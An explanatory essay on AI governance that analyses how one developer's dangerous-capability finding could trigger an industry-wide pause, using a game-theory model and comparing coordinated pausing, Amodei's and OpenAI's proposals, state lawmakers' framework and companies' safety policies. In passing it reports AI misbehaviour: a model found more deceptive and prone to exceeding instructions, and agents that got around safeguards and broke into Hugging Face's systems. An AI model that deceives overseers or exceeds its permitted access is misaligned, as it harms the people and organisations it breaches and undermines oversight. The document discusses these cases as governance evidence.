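# Regulatory triggers that turn one AI developer's threshold finding into an industry-wide pause

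## Why a developer that finds a dangerous capability loses by pausing alone

An industry-wide trigger is a rule under which one AI developer's discovery of a dangerous ability in its own model leads a regulator to restrict every developer at that level. No country appears to have a complete scheme of this kind in force. Some laws require developers to report certain information, companies have written their own safety policies, and researchers have proposed ways to make a report lead to a halt. The argument for linking these measures is that a company that pauses alone for safety falls behind competitors that continue. A company that expects this has a reason not to pause, or not to look very hard for dangers that would justify pausing.

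### Tests, thresholds and pauses

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model, and a developer cannot fully choose in advance what the model will be able to do. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett (2023) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts from the premise that new abilities can appear unintentionally and unpredictably as models grow, and that some of them may be dangerous.

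Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model can do a particular harmful thing, such as finding weaknesses in software, manipulating people or helping to design a biological weapon. Testers try to elicit the ability. If they fail, the model may still have it, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave an outside team, ARC Evals, early access for this purpose, and the team concluded that the version it tested lacked such abilities.

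A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic would regard another threshold, for AI research, as crossed if its models could replace its whole research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if automation had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The company reworded that threshold in April 2026 and again in July, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A threshold finding is a developer's or evaluator's conclusion that a particular model has reached a threshold, or that nobody can rule this out.

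After finding a dangerous capability, a developer may pause several different activities. It can stop training runs, including the fine-tuning that adapts a finished model. It can stop its own staff from using the model, which matters a great deal once the model helps to build its successor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. The developer can also hold back release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026. In *AI #163*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described how the company gave that model only to cybersecurity firms, so that they could patch software. Finally, the developer can leave the research behind the model unpublished, so that others cannot quickly reproduce it.

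Alaga and Schuett propose pausing training, release and publication, and restricting access to similar models already on the market. They are less sure about stopping the research itself, and they do not list internal use separately. What a pause covers affects both safety and cost. A developer that delays a release loses sales but can keep making its models more capable, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as slowing development.

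### A game with two developers

Suppose two equally strong developers both learn that models at their current level are dangerous. Each must decide whether to pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. The numbers that follow are assumed values in arbitrary units, not measurements.

A developer that pauses loses 10 through idle computers and late products, whatever its rival does. If the rival continues, the pausing developer also loses a further 30 to it, the first-mover penalty. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), this penalty would consist of customers, investors and the best researchers, who all drift towards whoever has the better model. Each developer also bears an expected accident loss (the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage) of 15 if both continue, 8 if only one does and zero if both pause. The developer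 that pauses alone still bears the loss of 8 because an accident at one company also hurts the other.

A developer that pauses alone therefore ends at −10 − 30 − 8 = −48, and one that continues alone ends at 30 − 8 = +22. The table gives all the outcomes, with the first developer's payoff listed first.

| | Second developer pauses | Second developer continues |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer pauses** | −10, −10 | −48, +22 |
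| **First developer continues** | +22, −48 | −15, −15 |

If its rival pauses, the first developer gets +22 by continuing and −10 by pausing, a difference of 32. If the rival continues, the first developer gets −15 by continuing and −48 by pausing, a difference of 33. Continuing is therefore better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both continue and end at −15, though both would have preferred the −10 of a joint pause.

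Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios applied the term to the AI companies in July 2026, when more than 1,200 of their employees signed a petition on slowing development. The petition cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Anthropic makes a similar argument to explain why it will not commit unilaterally to its own recommendations for the industry.

A developer that pauses while its rival continues gives up 40 (its own 10 and the 30 that goes to the rival), and in return its expected accident loss falls from 15 to 8. The rival's expected loss also falls by 7, though the rival gives up nothing. The accident losses in the table are only the developers' own and exclude harm to everybody else, so the joint pause is better here even for two entirely selfish companies.

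Talking would not be enough, because even if both developers promise to pause, each still gains 32 by breaking the promise. A contract with penalties could in principle enforce the promises, but competitors who agree to restrict their output risk an antitrust case. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing statutory safe harbours offer only partial protection.

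A rule that binds both developers removes the two outcomes in which one pauses and the other continues, and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Each developer then gets −10 if both pause or −15 if both continue, and each would accept the rule if asked beforehand. Without the rule, a developer that acts on a threshold finding has to pause alone, and gets −48 if its rival continues. Under the rule, it acts by reporting the finding, which leads both developers to pause at −10 each.

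A government order to pause removes this disadvantage only if it also covers the developer's rivals. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a report that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz, a critic of the decision, objected in *AI #173* (writing as thezvi) that rival and older models could easily find the same software weaknesses. The cause was a safeguard failure, not a threshold finding, but an order that covers only one company still legally forces it to pause alone.

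### Where other models give a different answer

The result depends more on the order of the payoffs than on their size, a point that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also makes about its own payoff matrix. That order can change. With the costs above, continuing is the better choice as long as it adds less than 40 to a developer's own expected accident loss, and in the table it adds 8 or 7. If the accident loss were instead 45 when one developer continues and 60 when both do, continuing against a rival that pauses would yield 30 − 45 = −15, which is worse than the −10 from pausing. Against a rival that continues, continuing would yield −60 and pausing −85. Each developer would then want to do whatever the other does, and the obstacle to a joint pause would be trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier writers, including Katzke and Futerman, who think the race between states has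 this form because the race itself makes war and loss of control more likely. If they are right, a trigger's job is easier, because it has to reassure the developers more than coerce them.

When the danger is small enough that the expected loss from both continuing is below 10, the two developers would rather both continue than both pause, so there is no dilemma for a rule to solve. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with a similar threshold. Two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each, while two who always develop unsafely can expect 68 before accounting for the chance that accumulated risk wipes them out. Developing safely together gives the higher expected score only if that chance exceeds about 13 per cent.

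A more serious challenge to the table is that real developers watch each other and respond, rather than choosing once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, while a safety line advances at a fixed, slower rate. The further the leading firm gets ahead of the line, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. At low risk, the firms race. At high risk, keeping pace with the safety line is stable and all-out racing is not. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last. In this model, two firms that both do better by holding back can do so without a regulator, as long as each can see the other's progress, because each is deterred by the threat that its rival will speed up in response.

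But they do not show that slowing down alone is profitable. In one worked example from the middle range, a firm with a small lead slows to the safe pace until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, while the rival races throughout. The firm earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Slowing first therefore reduces its earnings by about 1.5 per cent, a much milder loss than the −48 in the table. By the same formula, two level firms that both kept to the safe pace would earn 0.4.

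In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress until release, because one firm can speed up and build a lead before the other reacts. The longer the delay, the harder restraint is to sustain. If safety advances at half the speed of all-out development, six months of hidden full-speed work give a lead worth three months at that speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The model is theoretical and assumes two firms, a safety line that both can see, and no direct cost of development. It still suggests that the reporting requirement in an industry-wide trigger would have some value even if no pause order followed.

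Developers have paused alone. OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 to tighten security and run more tests, a step that 80,000 Hours describes as expensive. The game treats pausing as all or nothing, but the ground lost presumably grows with each week. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a plan that limits this loss, in which one company pauses, moves its staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. He also doubts that it is easier to get a company to promise to pause once others do than to get it to pause, because keeping the promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals, which companies seldom do. An official order would give companies a clear signal to act on. Where no such order is available, his plan remains the better option, provided that the danger is not too urgent for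 the company to wait and see whether anyone follows.

### What the game takes for granted

The two developers in this example are equal. If one of them had a pause cost of 20, perhaps because its funding was about to run out, it would prefer joint continuation at −15 to a joint pause at −20. It would then oppose the rule or seek an exemption, and someone would have to decide which developers the pause covers. Unequal developers may also be tempted to misuse the trigger. Alaga and Schuett foresee a leading developer that dishonestly triggers a pause to delay its competitors, and a trailing developer that wants a pause so it can catch up.

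The example also assumes that both developers know the danger. In practice, one company has run a test on one model, and its rivals and the regulator have to decide whether to believe the result. Suppose the accident losses are zero if the finding is a false alarm. A joint pause means giving up 10 in either case and saves 15 only if the finding is correct, so it is worthwhile only if the finding has more than a two-in-three chance of being correct. This is the argument for an independent check, but checking requires access to test results that may be commercially valuable, or dangerous in the wrong hands. Because the developer is the first to know, it can also suppress the finding, or avoid having anything to report by not testing.

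A halt also works only if developers obey it. A developer whose rival has stopped gains 32 by continuing in secret, so the expected penalty has to exceed 32. If inspectors would catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 128. A developer in another country may face no fine, and for it a national halt has the same effect as its rivals there pausing voluntarily. How much it gains depends on how much it relied on those rivals' work. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones closely, which would reduce their gain from an American halt but not eliminate it.

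An industry-wide trigger therefore requires a series of steps, and it can fail at any of them. A developer tests its model and reports a threshold finding. A regulator checks the finding and issues a halt order, a legal act that imposes restrictions and sets their scope, length and end conditions. The order has to cover the developers that could otherwise overtake the one that reported. The last step is resumption, which the table leaves out because it assigns the pause a fixed loss. If the loss from a joint pause grows steadily with time, each developer loses more than 15 when the pause runs over 50% longer than planned, and both would have done better to continue.

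## Proposals for turning one finding into a halt for every developer

Coordinated pausing, a scheme Alaga and Schuett published in 2023, is the nearest thing to a full design for an industry-wide trigger. It would make a finding at one company the reason for a halt at another. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and a group of American state lawmakers proposed other plans for slowing AI development. These are closer to current politics, and Anthropic's would give a regulator strong powers, but none of them has such a trigger. They would either have each developer prove that its own model is safe or have all developers slow down regardless of test results.

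### The five steps of coordinated pausing

The scheme begins with dangerous-capability evaluations of every frontier model. A model "fails" when testers find a sufficiently dangerous ability in it, and its developer then pauses work on it and on similar models. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their similar models. During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, investigates why it failed, retrains it to be safer and adds controls, such as releasing it in stages or without internet access. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold.

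A coordinated pause starts each time a model fails a test, whereas a general moratorium, such as the one an open letter called for in 2023, would start on a date its supporters chose.

Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous an ability has to be to trigger a pause. They want a high threshold, because a pause is very intrusive and should be rare, but they also want few false negatives, which a high threshold makes more likely. They also do not define a "similar" model, though they mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures. The choice of measure matters because if similarity meant size, for example, a rival that had reached the same dangerous ability with a smaller model could carry on.

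Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher threshold for resuming than for stopping, so that the model has to pass a wider and harder set of tests. They also expect rivals, whose own models may not have failed any tests, to want to resume before the developer that made the finding. If the rules let them, that developer will restart last and suffer the first-mover penalty after all.

A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, because developers limited to small models can keep improving their methods and then apply them with their full computing power. For this reason, Alaga and Schuett want restrictions that slow capability research, which is hard to reconcile with their doubts about whether a pause should cover research at all.

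### Four ways to organise the pause

The five steps leave open who carries them out. Alaga and Schuett describe four arrangements, which range from goodwill to law.

| | Who tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who permits resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Developers, outside testers or both | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer for itself |
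| **Pausing agreement** | An outside auditor | The developer that made the finding | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| **Mutual auditor** | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| **Legal requirement** | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results before they release a model, and outsiders press them to stop if the results look bad. This needs no contract or statute and can adapt quickly. But public pressure has to outweigh money, prestige and national interest, and a single developer that ignores it could cause severe harm. A developer that tests its own models can also, intentionally or not, run the tests in a way that keeps it below the threshold. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other arrangements.

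In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. In response, thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, suggested that Anthropic voluntarily reciprocate by releasing no new top-level model until about the end of the year, unless a rival caught up.

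A pausing agreement would turn this kind of expectation into a contract. Each developer would commit to hire an outside tester, to tell the other parties if one of its models fails, and to pause when any of them reports a failure. An independent arbitrator would settle disputes. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with a third party. Alaga and Schuett suggest that this could be the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, and that the Forum could make pausing a condition of membership. They think this version would also avoid the antitrust problem of a deal between competitors.

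Courts find it hard to force a company to carry out a contract, so a developer that had agreed to pause could keep working and pay the penalty if that cost less than pausing. Alaga and Schuett propose penalties that grow with revenue, and they suggest that cloud providers could use their terms of service to cut off computing power during a pause. They doubt, however, that developers would sign such a contract.

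According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could host a pausing agreement and write the common tests and thresholds the agreement needs, although he mentions no plan to require members to pause.

With a mutual auditor, every developer signs with the same testing organisation and lets it evaluate all its frontier models. Each promises to pause when the auditor tells it to, even if another company's model failed, and to resume only with the auditor's permission. All developers then face the same tests, and the auditor can use its access to the models to check, to some extent, whether they have stopped. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that this came close to the best compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept.

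Alaga and Schuett could name only one organisation able to do the auditing at the time, ARC Evals. They also expected developers to hesitate before giving one auditor the power to trigger a pause that could cost them millions or even billions of dollars. Using several auditors would spread that power, but developers would then have to agree on a common threshold across different tests. The testing also carries some risk, because the auditor deliberately tries to bring out dangerous behaviour. Alaga and Schuett compare it to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities to study them.

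Under either contract, one company's failed test stops all the signatories. A developer that never signed can continue and gain ground on them.

### When a regulator alerts the other developers

The remaining arrangement puts the duty to test and pause into law, and Alaga and Schuett think governments should eventually adopt it. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The law requires the developer to pause work on the model and notify the regulator immediately. The regulator alerts the other developers. The auditor investigates with the developer's cooperation and under the regulator's supervision, and recommends whether work should resume. The regulator makes the final decision. It also has investigative powers and can fine developers that disobey.

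The crucial step for an industry-wide trigger is the regulator's alert to other developers, and the scheme is ambiguous about whether they must then pause. When Alaga and Schuett describe how the law would work, the regulator alerts the other developers, "asking them to also suspend similar activities". But in their overview of the four arrangements, the regulator enforces both the individual and the coordinated pause.

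If the regulator can only ask rivals to stop, the law forces the developer that made the finding to stop but leaves its rivals free to continue, which is the outcome a trigger is supposed to prevent. That developer would be worse off than with no law, because it could no longer choose to continue. It would therefore have a stronger reason to avoid making such a finding, though the compulsory outside auditor would make that harder. The scheme is an industry-wide trigger only if the regulator can order rivals to stop and fine them enough to make them obey.

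A request would still have some force, because rivals would learn of a danger they might not have known to test for. Alaga and Schuett also expect public pressure on developers that do no testing of their own, once people know that another company's model has failed and several developers have paused. But they consider this same pressure too weak under voluntary pausing.

A legal requirement applies even to developers that would never sign a contract, and it is the only one of the four arrangements that involves democratic institutions in the decision to pause. As with most regulation, legislation takes time, developers may lobby for weaker rules, and a government friendly to the industry may not want its regulator to enforce them. Lawmakers would also have to define "frontier AI model" and "dangerous capabilities" in terms that stay accurate as the technology changes.

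Alaga and Schuett consider two ways to lighten this burden. One is to license private auditors as regulators. The government would set the aims, and each developer would have to buy supervision from a licensed auditor, which could order a pause. The other is to use powers that agencies already have, such as those of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency. The commission was investigating OpenAI at the time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since claimed that the US government could already require companies to pace frontier development with little preparation. A commenter objected that no law lets anyone do this.

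As evidence that experts take pausing seriously, Alaga and Schuett cite a 2023 survey of 51 respondents. 98 per cent agreed somewhat or strongly that companies trying to build human-level AI should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93 per cent thought that these companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous ones. The survey was small and predates all current models, and its statement about pausing did not specify whether a finding at one company should stop the others. Respondents were noticeably less supportive of companies scrutinising one another's work, which scored 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that the benefits of coordinated pausing are plausible but untested.

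### Amodei's five principles for a law

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. None of these steps depends on a finding about a particular model. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown.

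The proposal became more specific in November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Diario TI's Spanish-language summary, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, describes what each would involve. The law would apply only to frontier companies.

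Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally and when they released it. They would also have to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers related to biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of human control. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work within every frontier company, much as supervisors do in banking.

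Amodei proposes the speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human participation. A developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic is adopting its own 14-day wait as an experiment.

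Under the pacing principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He does not propose values for the thresholds.

These powers apply to one model at a time. If developer A's model passes a threshold without adequate safeguards, the agency blocks that model. Developer B can continue unless its own model does the same. Diario TI reports no provision that would extend the block on A to B. Such a provision would also fit poorly with Amodei's general position. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be safe.

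The waiting period can apply to each model separately without penalising the leader. Suppose A finishes a model on day 0 and B finishes an equally capable one on day 45. With a 90-day wait, A can start using its model for capability research on day 90 and B on day 135. A keeps its 45-day lead because both developers must wait the same fixed time. If the agency extended A's wait but not B's, A could lose the lead.

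Amodei shares one premise with the advocates of a trigger. According to Diario TI's summary, he argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. He wants every company to follow the same safety rules, and a legislature could add a trigger to those rules by requiring the agency, whenever it blocked one model, to suspend work on all models at the same level until it had examined them. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so a state could in principle add such a clause itself.

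In describing the testing principle, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) mentions only a power to ban a model's release. A law limited to that power would let the developer keep using a dangerous model internally, including to build the next one.

thezvi supports Amodei's principles but doubts whether the first three have teeth. He thinks that a company could satisfy a reporting rule without taking it seriously, that the major developers already test their models before release, and that embedded evaluators have not received the full access that the companies promised. He would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. The answer would help to settle whether Amodei objects to halts in general or only to halts that leave some competitors running.

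### OpenAI's shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a memo called "People must remain in control of the future". Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises its two principles. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, can become relative to people, though the limits could change as confidence in safety methods grows. The second is that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

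Altman and Brockman want shared standards because of the first-mover penalty. But neither principle would make a finding at OpenAI a reason to stop Google. Each developer would have to justify itself when it reached a threshold, and a developer below the limit could keep approaching it regardless of what the leader had found there. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

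They do suggest a metric, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model assigned probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and if it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

A regulator that restricts every developer "at that level" needs some measure of this kind to tell which developers have reached it, but perplexity is not yet good enough. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not fully reflect the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI calculated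 its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity also measures general ability, so two models with equal scores could differ in whether they can help to make a weapon.

凤凰网 also notes that Altman and Brockman do not mention government intervention. Altman had been more open to it in September. In Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he welcomes a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but thinks companies can begin without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. His example is safety cases, which are explicit arguments that a step is safe. OpenAI now prepares them before training runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities substantially. This moves part of the checking from release to training, but only for OpenAI's own models.

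### The state lawmakers' pacing framework

On 3 September 2026, lawmakers who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would jointly negotiate a framework that third parties could verify, to slow development until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities.

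The lawmakers' framework is closest to the pausing agreement among Alaga and Schuett's four arrangements. It has no trigger, because the lawmakers want pacing to begin at once and do not tie it to any future test result. They leave the companies to set the thresholds, the penalties and the conditions for returning to full speed. They intend the framework to operate alongside government action, which they expect to be too slow on its own.

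One company's discoveries helped prompt the appeal. The California State Senate's press release, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, refers to reports that OpenAI's agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also mentions the unveiling of GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The lawmakers responded to events at OpenAI by asking every developer to slow down. Under an industry-wide trigger, a regulator could require the same slowdown.

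### The case for stopping only the leader

Amodei's pacing principle and the thresholds in the OpenAI memo both resemble a stop-at-threshold rule, under which each developer halts only when its own model reaches the threshold. Some people have argued that this rule is sufficient. On their account, the leading developer has to stop at a threshold until it can show that it understands its model well enough to continue. If it succeeds, it continues to the next threshold. If it cannot, the other developers catch up and have to stop at the same point. This is safe as long as the thresholds are in the right places, because a model that has not reached one is not yet dangerous.

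Under this approach, nobody has to define a "similar" model, and a false alarm at one company does not affect the others. Developers also have a reason to work on safety before they reach the threshold, because good preparation shortens the pause.

But it does not protect a developer that makes a finding early. Suppose A again reaches the threshold on day 0, with B 45 days behind, and needs 90 days to satisfy the agency. B learns of A's trouble, prepares its safeguards while it is still training, and passes on day 45, which puts A 45 days behind. A common halt, which stops both developers from day 0 to day 90, would have preserved A's lead. Leads in this industry are short enough for the difference to matter. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

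The safety argument also assumes that a threshold for the danger already exists. If a developer discovers an ability nobody anticipated, its rivals have no threshold at which to stop and may develop the same ability without noticing. A common halt would give everyone time to write a test for it. The case for stopping only the leader is therefore strongest for familiar dangers that testers can measure reliably.

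The case for a common halt also depends on the kind of danger. If a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, its developer may be able to contain it while weaker rival models continue to improve. A model that deceives its overseers, copies itself or greatly speeds up AI research could do harm during training or internal use, and several rivals may be only months from the same ability. Someone might therefore want a common halt after a finding of deception or self-copying, but not after a hacking finding. The Hugging Face break-in weakens this distinction. OpenAI's agents got around the company's safeguards, so a model with strong hacking abilities may be harder to contain than the argument assumes.

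### How much of a trigger each proposal contains

A contract between developers counts here as only part of an industry-wide trigger, because no regulator imposes the restriction.

| Proposal | What starts the restriction | Whom it restricts | Who can enforce it | Industry-wide trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | A failed test at any developer | Developers that choose to stop | Nobody | Part: the finding is a signal to all, with no compulsion |
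| **Pausing agreement** | A failed test at any signatory | All signatories with similar models | The other signatories | Part: a trigger by contract, with no regulator |
| **Mutual auditor** | A failed test at any signatory | All signatories with similar models | The auditor | Part: a trigger by contract, with no regulator |
| **Legal pausing requirement** | A failed test at any frontier developer | That developer, and rivals with similar models | The regulator | Yes, if the regulator can order rivals to stop; only part of one if it can merely ask |
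| **Amodei's five principles** | An unacceptable risk or a crossed threshold in a developer's own model | The developer of that model | The regulator | Part: tests, thresholds and blocking powers, but no link to rivals |
| **Altman and Brockman's memo** | A developer's own approach to a shared threshold | That developer | Not specified | Part: shared thresholds only |
| **State lawmakers' framework** | An agreement to begin immediately | All developers that join | Not specified, though third parties would verify | Part: a common slowdown that no finding sets off |

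## What developers' safety policies promise to tell governments

Every version of an industry-wide trigger starts with a report, and where no law requires one, the developer decides whether to make it. Frontier developers publish safety policies in which they set their own thresholds and state what they will do when a model reaches them. A notification clause in such a policy commits the company to telling a government about a threshold finding. Anthropic had one in 2025 and has since dropped it. OpenAI mainly promises to inform the public when it releases a model. Both companies have also written clauses about what they may do if a rival is less careful, and these have the opposite effect from a trigger.

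### Anthropic's promise of 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in March 2025, included a one-sentence promise to inform a "relevant" US government body whenever one of the company's models needs safeguards beyond the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard. Version 2.2 kept the same wording six weeks later. ASL-2 safeguards applied to all Anthropic's models at the time and included security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. The next level, ASL-3, added protection against determined misuse and against theft of the model by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups.

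Under version 2.2, Anthropic would first check whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. A model met that standard after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of fine-tuning and similar gains. Anthropic would then test the model fully, ideally within about a month. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether it was safely below every threshold. If they could not show that it was, the company would treat the model as having passed the threshold and move to ASL-3. The notice therefore covered dangerous abilities that Anthropic could not rule out, as well as those it had demonstrated. This is useful in a trigger because conclusive evidence may come late.

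The clause sets no deadline and lets Anthropic choose the recipient, which might be an agency with no power over any other developer. Version 2.2 had four thresholds, two for weapons and two for AI research, ranging from helping a science graduate make a known weapon to dramatically speeding up AI progress. Reaching any of them would have led to the same notice, and Anthropic did not promise to say which one had been reached. Hacking had no threshold. Anthropic listed it as an ability that needed further investigation and might call for stronger safeguards, so a serious cybersecurity finding would have led to a notice only if the company had decided that ASL-2 was no longer enough.

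Anthropic would normally publish a summary of its test results when it released a model. In a footnote, it wrote that for models it trains further or uses in a limited way without releasing them, it "currently" expected it would "likely" share evaluation details with a US government body instead. This would have given officials more information than the notice alone, and earlier, but "likely" is much weaker than the "will" of the main clause. In another footnote, the company mentioned a plan to give government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum its confidential list of worrying weapons-related abilities, which would have helped a regulator understand what a notice meant.

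Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that the company did not yet have. The pause would cover any model with comparable or greater capabilities and last until the security was in place. Together with the notice, this provided the first half of a trigger, in which the developer makes a finding, stops and tells the government. But the government had no duty to act on the information, and other developers could continue.

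### What took its place in 2026

The notice is absent from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026. None of the eight governance commitments Anthropic lists there is to inform a government. The company's log of the four smaller updates since version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, does not mention removing the promise, so Anthropic probably dropped it in version 3.0. Anthropic still plans to tell policymakers about the most worrying ways in which AI could help create new biological or chemical weapons, and to recommend ways of detecting them early. It could do this without revealing what a particular model can do. The company deals with its legal duties in separate documents, so it may still report to governments despite the omission.

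Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months discussing whether it believes it has crossed any of its thresholds. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it finds that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research than any it has analysed before, it promises an analysis within 30 days.

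The timing could matter a great deal to a regulator. In the earlier example, a developer reaches a threshold 45 days before its rival. If the finding concerns automated AI research in a model in internal use, the developer must publish its analysis by day 30, which leaves a regulator 15 days to check it and draft an order before the rival reaches the threshold too. If the finding had to wait for the next regular report, the rival might pass the threshold months before the report appears.

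These promises don't cover a model that could help make biological weapons if Anthropic uses it only internally and it poses no unusual risk of sabotage or automated research. Risk Reports and the 30-day rule cover an unreleased model only if it poses one of those two risks. Version 2.2 would have called for Anthropic to notify the US government of the same finding, so officials would learn less about this kind of danger under the newer policy, and learn it later.

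Anthropic may redact the public reports, for example to protect trade secrets or keep dangerous information from spreading. The full text must go to the board of directors, at least 200 employees, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. If a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions are extensive, outside reviewers must see a nearly unredacted version. The policy gives no government agency a comparable right.

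### What OpenAI undertakes to disclose

OpenAI makes its promises in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. When it published the second, OpenAI (2026) said the first was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A "High" ability significantly increases an existing danger and requires safeguards before release. A "Critical" ability creates a new kind of danger and requires safeguards while the model is still in development. In the section on transparency, OpenAI promises to publish test results and reasoning for major releases, to have outsiders test the model's abilities where OpenAI thinks this necessary, to have them test the safeguards, and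 to consult independent experts if its own advisers want this. The section does not promise to notify governments. Officials who relied on the published results would learn of a dangerous ability at release, along with everybody else, although by OpenAI's own definition a Critical ability is dangerous well before then. The framework does provide for consulting the US government about nuclear and radiological abilities, because the relevant knowledge is classified.

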